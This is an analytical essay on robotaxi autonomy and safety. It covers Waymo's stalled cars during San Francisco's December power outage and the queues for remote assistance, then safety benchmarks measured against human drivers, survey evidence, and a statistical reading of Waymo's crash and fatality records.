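Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, suspected that the cars' requests for help were queuing before Waymo confirmed it. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what the shortage of staff would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants dealt with them mattered. A company that treats each car as a separate case could spend time on a car that can't move until another has left.

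Waymo counted 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA's statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled confuses stops with cars.

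The total probably overstates the problem with dark traffic lights. Waymo points out that it includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic or another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Even if every stop had been at a dark light, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. But the total leaves out waits of less than two minutes.

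A stationary car can be a serious problem. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a bus or tram by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

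Some of this contradicts Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon. Well before the surge in requests, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews. SFMTA admits that its staff were too busy to record everything and that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Its 42 incidents are probably an undercount, but they are too few to show that Waymo caused most of the gridlock.

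### What Waymo changed

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That is partly right, because a company that watched its queue closely could have taken cars off the road sooner. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available or brings in more staff. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

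But the cars were waiting because Waymo had designed them to, and it changed that too. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context at dark junctions. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told a city hearing in March that in a regional power cut, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

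If Jain is right, the cars could cross dark junctions all along, and many of the questions that caused the backlog were unnecessary. This supports McNamara's argument that the number of requests overstates how often the cars need help. It also shows that unnecessary questions can do harm if a car won't move without an answer. The new arrangement still relies on information from outside the car. Waymo now sends the fleet one message instead of hundreds of separate answers. This is far less work, but the message has to be correct and arrive in time.

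The hearing didn't establish whether Waymo has enough people for the next emergency. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to operating cars or to say when the company would increase its capacity. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published the number of assistants on duty and its fleet size, so anyone could calculate a rough average. The supervisors would have learned more from the number of assistants available at 5 p.m. on 20 December and how many of them had the right certification.

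Missy Cummings, who has compared robotaxi assistance with drone operations, thinks regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California has since required companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state also requires training for remote assistants. These rules should help an ambulance crew stuck behind a Waymo, but they don't limit how long a car may wait for an assistant's answer.

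A better response to dark traffic lights won't necessarily help cars handle other unexpected situations. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that Waymo's cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for as the company expanded. An earthquake could close roads, damage mobile networks and knock out traffic lights at the same time, and cars would then need help with several kinds of problem.

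### Is it enough to be able to stop?

The companies say their cars need people to provide a good service but not to stay safe. Waymo says that a car that loses contact with its assistants can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If so, the cars wouldn't crash just because no assistants were available. *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*, a Financial Times column published in The Irish Times, suggests applauding the companies for keeping people around. It argues that machines don't get tired or drunk, but they struggle with things like a construction worker's gestures, and any safe system should have a backup. It criticizes the companies for revealing so little about these people.

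Markey's office draws the opposite conclusion from the same design. It argues that a car that pulls over when it can't reach an assistant relies on that assistant to deal with difficult situations. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a company may have other reasons for stopping a disconnected car, even one that could finish the trip. Motional says it stops disconnected cars out of caution and to keep track of its fleet.

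The power cut is a harder case for the companies, because Waymo blames slow answers, not a lost connection. A car that detects it has no connection is supposed to look for somewhere to pull over. On 20 December, cars with a working connection waited at junctions because their requests for help were queued. Slow help may have been worse for traffic than no help. The cars might have avoided much of the trouble if they had waited only for a set time, then either treated the junction as a four-way stop or moved out of the way.

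Smith thinks a car's SAE level could depend on what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, it is Level 4. If it just stops in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably the better label. He has been pushing for four years for J3016 to set a minimum standard for a safe stop.

Level 3 seems the wrong label for these cars, because Waymo's assistants couldn't have taken over the driving. Under J3016, a stop in a traffic lane can also count as a safe stop, and a stationary car at a dark junction is unlikely to hit anyone. But Smith is right that the definition needs a minimum. The car hadn't hit anything, yet it still put the patient waiting for that ambulance in danger. Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car is, how long it stays there and who needs to get past, so a system that ignores these things can't always stop safely.

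If Waymo fixed this so that its cars always waited somewhere harmless, the cars would be independent in the sense that matters most to other road users. They might still need people to finish some trips, and how much that matters depends largely on how often it happens. A driver who once phoned for advice on getting around a parked lorry could still be a good driver, but one who had to do so every day would seem to lack part of the skill.

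The ceiling of 11 seconds per mile is compatible with both a fleet that could manage without remote assistants and one that couldn't. Suppose all of Waymo's remote assistants stopped work for a week while the fleet drove four million miles, its weekly distance in February. If a problem that a car could never solve alone came up once every 100,000 miles, about six cars a day would get stuck. A few tow trucks could deal with them, and it would be reasonable to call the fleet independent. If it came up once every 1,000 miles, about 570 cars a day would get stuck, nearly a fifth of the fleet, and the service would soon collapse.

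The CPUC's data on stoppage events could narrow this range, at least for the longer stops. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject the companies' confidentiality claims so that the city's emergency planners can see where the cars stop and for how long. Waymo first refused to release the figures for the power cut, then released them voluntarily, but said it still claimed confidentiality for the rest.

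## How safe must a self-driving car be, and compared with whom?

A car could drive without any human help and still drive badly. Whether it would count as fully self-driving depends on whether the definition includes safety. SAE International's J3016 leaves safety out because it only sorts systems by who or what does the driving. In Britain, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 only if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally", according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety standard.

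### Is a bad driver still a driver?

A system can drive badly and still be driving, just as a person can. If an empty car hits a hedge, its system was driving, because nobody else was. It would also be odd to make safety part of the definition, because a software update that doubled a car's crash rate might then stop the car from being self-driving, even though no human had taken over any of the work.

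The opposite argument starts from the fact that people stop watching the road when they hear that a car is fully self-driving. Koopman estimates that engineers had handled 98% of the problem of making cars drive themselves thirty years ago, and that the last 2% is the hard part. A car of that era could probably have gone some way down a quiet motorway with nobody in it. Few people would call it fully self-driving, because it still needed a person to watch for situations it couldn't handle.

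Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different words. "Self-driving" describes who or what does the driving, so a car can be self-driving even if its system drives badly. "Fully" suggests that the car doesn't need a supervisor, which is true only if it drives well enough without one. Deciding what counts as well enough requires a standard, and nearly everyone sets it by comparison with human drivers.

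### Which human drivers?

The usual starting point is that an automated car should be no riskier than a car with a human driver. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that engineers call this a "positive risk balance". The standard is imprecise unless it specifies which human driver the car is compared with. According to a talk by Koopman (2024), 28% of road deaths involve driving under the influence, 26% speeding and 9% distraction. A 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old, and the death rate per mile varies by a factor of 3.4 between American states.

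The choice of comparison driver makes a large difference. Suppose that drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles and cause all of the 28% of deaths that occur in crashes involving them. Everyone else then causes 72% of deaths over 99% of the miles, so their risk per mile is about 73% of the average. A car that was 10% safer than the average driver would be roughly 24% more dangerous than a sober driver. The real gap is probably smaller, since some of those crashes would have happened even if the driver had been sober, but a sober person who switched to such a car could still be at greater risk.

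Safety depends on the vehicle as well as the driver. The average car in the United States is more than 12 years old, and *Regulating Robotaxis* points out that moving trips into newer ordinary cars could by itself make those trips significantly safer. Some of a new robotaxi's safety advantage over the average car may therefore come from its brakes and airbags.

A stricter comparison is with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's computer model of such a driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), estimates how soon the driver would brake or swerve once a dangerous situation began to develop. In 2022 Waymo ran the model through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in the role of a driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's self-driving system avoided 75%.

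No real person stays that alert all day, so NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions. It is less demanding about judgement, because the model starts with the conflict, which a good driver would often have prevented by slowing down. Waymo designed both the benchmark and the system that beat it.

### "Careful and competent"

British law uses a standard that covers judgement too. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three options for how safe self-driving cars should be: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest.

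The 2024 Act requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer with them than without them. In June 2026 the UK government proposed setting the minimum at the careful and competent standard, and no higher. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding more than a planned United Nations regulation, which uses nearly the same words, would delay the cars and their benefits. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

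"Careful and competent" means better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. How much better is unclear. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), one participant thought half of drivers would qualify, while others thought the standard should match the best 5%. The report recommends telling people that it means the very best drivers, which is a higher standard than the government describes.

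Officials intend to judge the cars mainly by how they behave. The draft's ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The UK government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because Britain has too few driverless cars to produce the data, local collision records are patchy, and the results would arrive only after the cars were on the road.

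Those are good reasons, but behaviour is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. An examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can assume a lot about how they would drive in other situations, because people have similar eyesight and common sense. The examiner doesn't have to check, for example, that the candidate knows a long bus is one object. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that followed the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it.

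### Should we wait until the cars are nearly perfect?

Some people want a much larger margin over humans. Claims Journal's *Survey* (2018) reports that researchers proposed calling the risk "tolerable" if self-driving cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and "broadly acceptable" only at about a hundred times, which is comparable to trains and airliners. No car on a shared road may be able to reach the second figure, since even perfect driving can't stop other people from crashing into it.

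Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the think tank RAND argue that waiting for a large safety margin would lead to more deaths. Their *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two hypothetical scenarios. In one, Americans can buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars are only 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

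Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions, and in all of them, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run than waiting. The main reason is that safe cars save lives only once people use them, and replacing a country's cars takes decades. They also assume that the cars learn from experience, so more miles on the road make them safer sooner.

The second assumption is easier to doubt. In the early future, the cars are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before anyone can buy one in the late future. Most of the extra 520,000 lives saved must therefore come from having very safe cars on the road earlier, since few people own one while the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If companies could make the same progress with simulation and safety drivers, regulators could wait until 2035 and lose far fewer lives by waiting.

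Kalra didn't recommend the 10% threshold either. She warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry, and thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the work.

Even if Kalra and Groves are right, their argument is about when to allow the cars on the road. A government could allow a car that was 10% safer than average without agreeing that it was fully self-driving.

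### Fewer deaths, but whose?

Total deaths can fall while the risk rises for some people. Imagine that human drivers kill 100 people in a city, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. Automated cars replace those drivers and kill 50 people, 20 in cars and 30 on foot. The total has halved, but walking has become 50% more dangerous, and the pedestrians never chose to take part. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer, and it is one of several reasons they think a lower net risk isn't enough.

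Their evidence that this has happened is suggestive at best. Of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department, 11 were near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. But as they acknowledge, the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so a robotaxi there has more chances to get in the way. Under the draft British principles, companies should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The word "disproportionate" leaves room for some increase, although elsewhere in the consultation the government says better overall safety shouldn't come at any group's expense.

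Koopman and Widen add that other cars may be the wrong comparison. Buses and trains are far safer than human-driven cars, so a robotaxi only as safe as a human driver would increase deaths if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

Another objection is that a mistake a person would rarely make, like the one with the bus, is a warning about situations the car hasn't met yet. Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make every type of mistake on their list. A crash also does the same harm whether its cause is strange or familiar, and the average already includes it. But if a system can lose track of the back half of a bus, its good record on ordinary streets is a poorer guide to how it would handle a fallen tree or a carnival float. Every car in the fleet also runs the same software, so thousands of cars may share the fault.

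How safe a self-driving car must be also depends on what the public will tolerate. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that Cruise had to shut down its operations even though it claimed its data showed a dramatic advantage over human drivers. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators, so the shutdown doesn't prove that a single crash can outweigh good statistics.

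Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who writes about trust in automated systems, sees a double standard. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, he compares the attention given to the Waymos that stalled during San Francisco's power cut with the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes involving human drivers on an average day. This is a fair criticism of the news. But he defends the cars by saying that none of them crashed and nobody was injured, which leaves out the delayed ambulance because a count of crashes wouldn't include it.

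### How safe do people want the cars to be?

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people in the UK. In it, 3.7% were willing to use an automated vehicle slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. The share rose to 36.8% if the vehicle was equally safe, which is the proposed British minimum, to 56.5% if it was slightly safer, and to three in four if it was much safer.

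Americans in an earlier study were even more demanding. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride would have to be for them to accept it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer, the level at which Kalra and Groves's early future begins. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving higher wanted safer cars. At high levels of safety, people were also more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe automated car.

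These answers depend a lot on the question. In a second British survey, Suraci found that support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10%, compared with no change. So the same 10% matters more to people thinking about the whole country than to people deciding whether to get in. In the Department for Transport workshops, the share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% to 72.6% after the organisers explained that it meant better than average. The 84 participants weren't a representative sample, but most of them rejected the average driver as too low a standard.

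Many people also don't believe that the cars have reached even that level. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7% thought the opposite. When asked which was safer to meet at a crosswalk, 61% chose the human-driven car and 11% the driverless one. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites an older study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did, though both groups may share these doubts.

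Only 4% of the people in YouGov's survey had ridden in a driverless car, so most were judging something they had never tried. Surveys like these are useful to companies seeking customers or ministers seeking public consent. They are a poor basis for a definition, because an advertising campaign could make people less worried about a car without making it more self-driving.

### A good average and a bad 5%

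The strictest benchmark is that a car must drive at least as safely as a human in all conditions. Being safer on average is a weaker requirement because it concerns only overall risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how engineers calculate this risk. For each kind of situation, they multiply how often the car meets it by the probability of a crash and the harm the crash would do, then add up the results.

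Suppose that a car has one fifth of a human driver's risk on 95% of its miles and three times the human risk on the other 5%, when it is snowing. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that snow makes no difference to humans. The car's overall risk, with the human level as 1, is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.19 + 0.15 = 0.34.

The company could truthfully advertise the car as 66% safer than a human driver. Yet anyone riding in it in snow would be three times as likely to be harmed as with a human driving, and the 5% of miles driven in snow would account for 44% of the car's total risk. The problem remains in a more realistic example, where snow doubles the risk for human drivers too. If the car is still three times as risky as they are in snow, its overall risk is only 47% of theirs.

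This car would fail the all-conditions test, but the test needs a sensible list of conditions. Snow, darkness and heavy rain are reasonable categories. With enough very narrow categories, such as driving near articulated buses in the rain, every car and every human driver would fail at least one, and each category would include too few miles to measure safety.

American regulators already do something similar without a list. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA hasn't historically considered whether a vehicle is safer than humans overall. It looks for a specific defect behind a pattern of harm, which is why Waymo had to recall its cars over how they handled school buses and flooded roads, regardless of its overall safety record.

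### Does refusing to drive count against a car?

The company in the example could also stop driving in snow. Its recorded risk would then fall from 0.34 to 0.2 of the human level, so it would do better on the average test. It still couldn't pass the all-conditions test, because it wouldn't drive in snow.

The effect on everyone's safety depends on what the passengers do instead. The table assumes that the same people want to make the same trips.

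| On the snowy 5% of miles | Risk from the other 95% | Risk from the snowy 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| People drive themselves | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Nobody travels | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

Refusing to drive in weather it can't handle is the safest thing this car can do, and a test that penalised refusal would encourage the company to send cars out anyway. Rural drivers in the Department for Transport workshops listed choosing not to drive in poor conditions as a sign of competence in human drivers too. One of the draft British principles is that cars should operate only within their limits, and European Union rules compare a system with human drivers in its own operating domain, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). Many passengers might not mind refusals. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 29% of Americans said they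 would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, and 11% in any conditions.

However, some people still have to drive in the snow. A nurse with a night shift can't always wait for it to melt, and if the taxis have stopped running, the nurse needs a licence, a car and enough practice to drive in those conditions. Semi-urban non-drivers in the same British workshops expected a careful and competent automated car to cope with snow. That expectation is reasonable, since people who can't drive are affected most when an automated car can't be used.

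Refusing to drive in some weather therefore seems to count against a car's range of operating conditions but not its safety. How much it counts should depend on what people do in the same weather. A car that stays in its depot during an ice storm is doing what a sensible driver would do, and even Level 5 allows it. But if it stays there in light snow while other people drive to work, it has failed to replace a human driver that day, however safely it drives in good weather.

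Refusing to drive in conditions it can't handle also counts in a car's favour only if it refuses in time, and snow can start when the car is already halfway across a bridge. Koopman thinks it is acceptable for a robotaxi to encounter a situation it can't handle, and that the real danger is a car that fails to recognise one. The Waymo on the flooded road in April detected the water but didn't stop.

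## What do Waymo's crash records show?

Waymo publishes its crash records and driverless mileage, so anyone can compare its cars with the usual benchmark, the average human driver. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Over that distance, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing death or serious injury than comparable human drivers (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

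The table shows the number of crashes behind these percentages, calculated from the figures on Waymo's safety page. The "expected" column is the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
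| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The 90% figure in older articles counts only crashes that caused serious injury or death, so it is comparable to the 95% figure, not the 82% one. Comparing it with 82% would wrongly suggest that the cars have got worse. It comes from the first 127 million miles, through September 2025, the period covered in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The figure was 92% when Waymo reported on 170 million miles and 94% when Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million. At today's human crash rate, all four percentages are consistent with about three serious crashes, so the figure may have risen simply because the cars drove another 144 million miles without a fourth.

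In these cities, Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93, and nine that injured a cyclist, against an expected 65. Koopman and Widen worry that a lower total could hide a higher risk for pedestrians, but here the risk to pedestrians seems to have been lower too. City totals can't show whether one district fared worse than another.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

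Waymo starts with the crash reports that federal rules require from companies with automated cars. These include very minor bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People rarely report such bumps to the police, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault.

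The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison because Waymo's own figures count each Waymo that crashes.

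Next, Waymo adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive. If people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 crashes per million miles. The city average might be two if most human driving is in the suburbs. Quartz (2026) describes the humans as driving "identical routes", which makes the match sound closer than it is. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, for example, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

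The human benchmark for injury crashes then needs a correction, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 accounts for the missing crashes and raises the human crash rate by 47%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any underreporting of those makes its cars look worse than they should compared with human drivers.

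The last step is to allow for luck, since a fleet with the same risk might have had 170 or 195 injury crashes instead of 183. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 183 injury crashes fit a true reduction of between 79% and 85%, and the three serious crashes fit one of between 85% and 99%. These intervals don't cover mistakes in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of how many crashes people fail to report.

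### How much could the benchmark be wrong?

Even if the estimated 82% reduction in injury crashes contained some fairly large errors, Waymo's cars would still have had far fewer of these crashes. Without any correction for unreported crashes, the reduction is 74%.

The human benchmark for San Francisco is a bigger concern. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so the Bay Area accounts for more than half of the expected crashes but only 30% of the miles. If the San Francisco benchmark is too high, the overall reduction is overstated. The reduction is 73% without the Bay Area, and 60% if the correction is also removed.

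Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that human drivers set far too low a bar. Suppose that a careful driver has half as many injury crashes as the average. Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than that driver. The advantage would fall to about 20% only if we also dropped the correction for unreported crashes and left out the Bay Area. That seems too pessimistic, because some injury crashes certainly go unreported.

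Another objection is that a Waymo often has nobody in it to injure, while an ordinary car always has at least a driver. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82%. This suggests that empty seats explain little of the result.

The figure for serious injuries may leave out some recent crashes, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it and marks the case "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time. But even if the true total were six instead of three, the reduction would still be 90%.

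### What other studies found

Waymo's staff have published earlier versions of this analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. The first, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano et al., 2023), found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles, sorted the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the latest data, the reduction in injury crashes is slightly larger for crashes involving only one vehicle (97%) than for those at intersections (96%), but intersections still account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404.

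Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers using insurance claims instead of police records. Other people file these claims against whoever was responsible for the car, so the results depend partly on blame. In 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a second study, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

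The second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims. So the recent models had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, which is far too small a difference to explain Waymo's results.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by raising the crash figure for human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read several companies' crash reports and removed the incidents that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024, they kept 22%. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million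 miles.

Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes alone, the difference was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, even though the researchers used a different method. They also found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, which is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis cause rear-end crashes by braking oddly.

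The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two analyses count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent rules about what people report may explain IIHS's low San Francisco figure. The disagreement is still a reason to distrust precise figures for a single city.

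IIHS isn't wholly independent of Waymo either. Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions, and it quotes an IIHS officer among its research partners. Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for its rivals.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If a fleet's intersection crashes fall by more than its other crashes, they will make up a smaller share of the total. The paper's findings are consistent with the reductions that Waymo's staff reported. But the mix can't show how often the cars crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

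Understanding AI's article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that had caused an injury or inflated an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In one, a pickup truck lost control, went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo writes these reports, so they may be biased in favor of its cars. Its main statistics include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't depend on how Waymo describes a crash.

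A low average doesn't mean every crash was excusable, though. In January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo hit a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The total of seven pedestrian injuries doesn't show whether a careful driver would have driven more slowly past a school at that hour.

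### Has Waymo driven far enough to show that it prevents deaths?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American death rate in 2022 as about 1.34 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about 3.6 deaths in 271.3 million miles.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. If the death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without a death is *e*^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so after about 3/*r* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than *r*. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. At the 2022 rate, the distance is about 224 million miles.

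Waymo has driven roughly that far, but not without a death. At least three people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. A driver then hit them from behind at high speed, killing one person and injuring several others. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle.
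- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, according to the company. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025).
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as police told CBS News in *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

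Waymo's analysis doesn't include the Dallas death because it ends in June and doesn't cover that city. That leaves two deaths, compared with the 3.6 expected at the human rate. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths about 30% of the time, so this is little evidence of an improvement. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a fifteenth of the human rate to twice it.

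Even this comparison isn't quite fair to Waymo, because the national rate counts deaths, while Waymo's total counts every fatal crash that one of its cars was in. A fatal crash involves about one and a half vehicles on average, so human-driven cars would have been in about five fatal crashes over the same distance. With five expected, the chance of two or fewer is 12%, which is still too high to rule out luck.

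Every death also increases the distance a fleet needs to drive. The table uses the 2022 rate and the same 95% standard as Kalra and Paddock.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 224 million |
| 1 | 354 million |
| 2 | 470 million |
| 3 | 579 million |

Waymo added about 50 million miles to its analysis between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would need about a year without another death to reach 470 million miles, and about a year and a half to reach 579 million.

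None of the three Waymos seems to have caused the crash, though for the first two this is largely the company's account. If we count only the deaths that each car's own driver caused, Waymo's total through June 2026 is zero, and human drivers would have caused at most 3.6 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars caused deaths at that human rate, the chance of seeing none would be about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But if a quarter of road deaths are mainly the fault of a pedestrian, or of nobody, the chance rises to between 6% and 7%, and the result narrowly misses the threshold. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's analysis doesn't cover. Because the result depends so much on these assumptions, it is encouraging at most.

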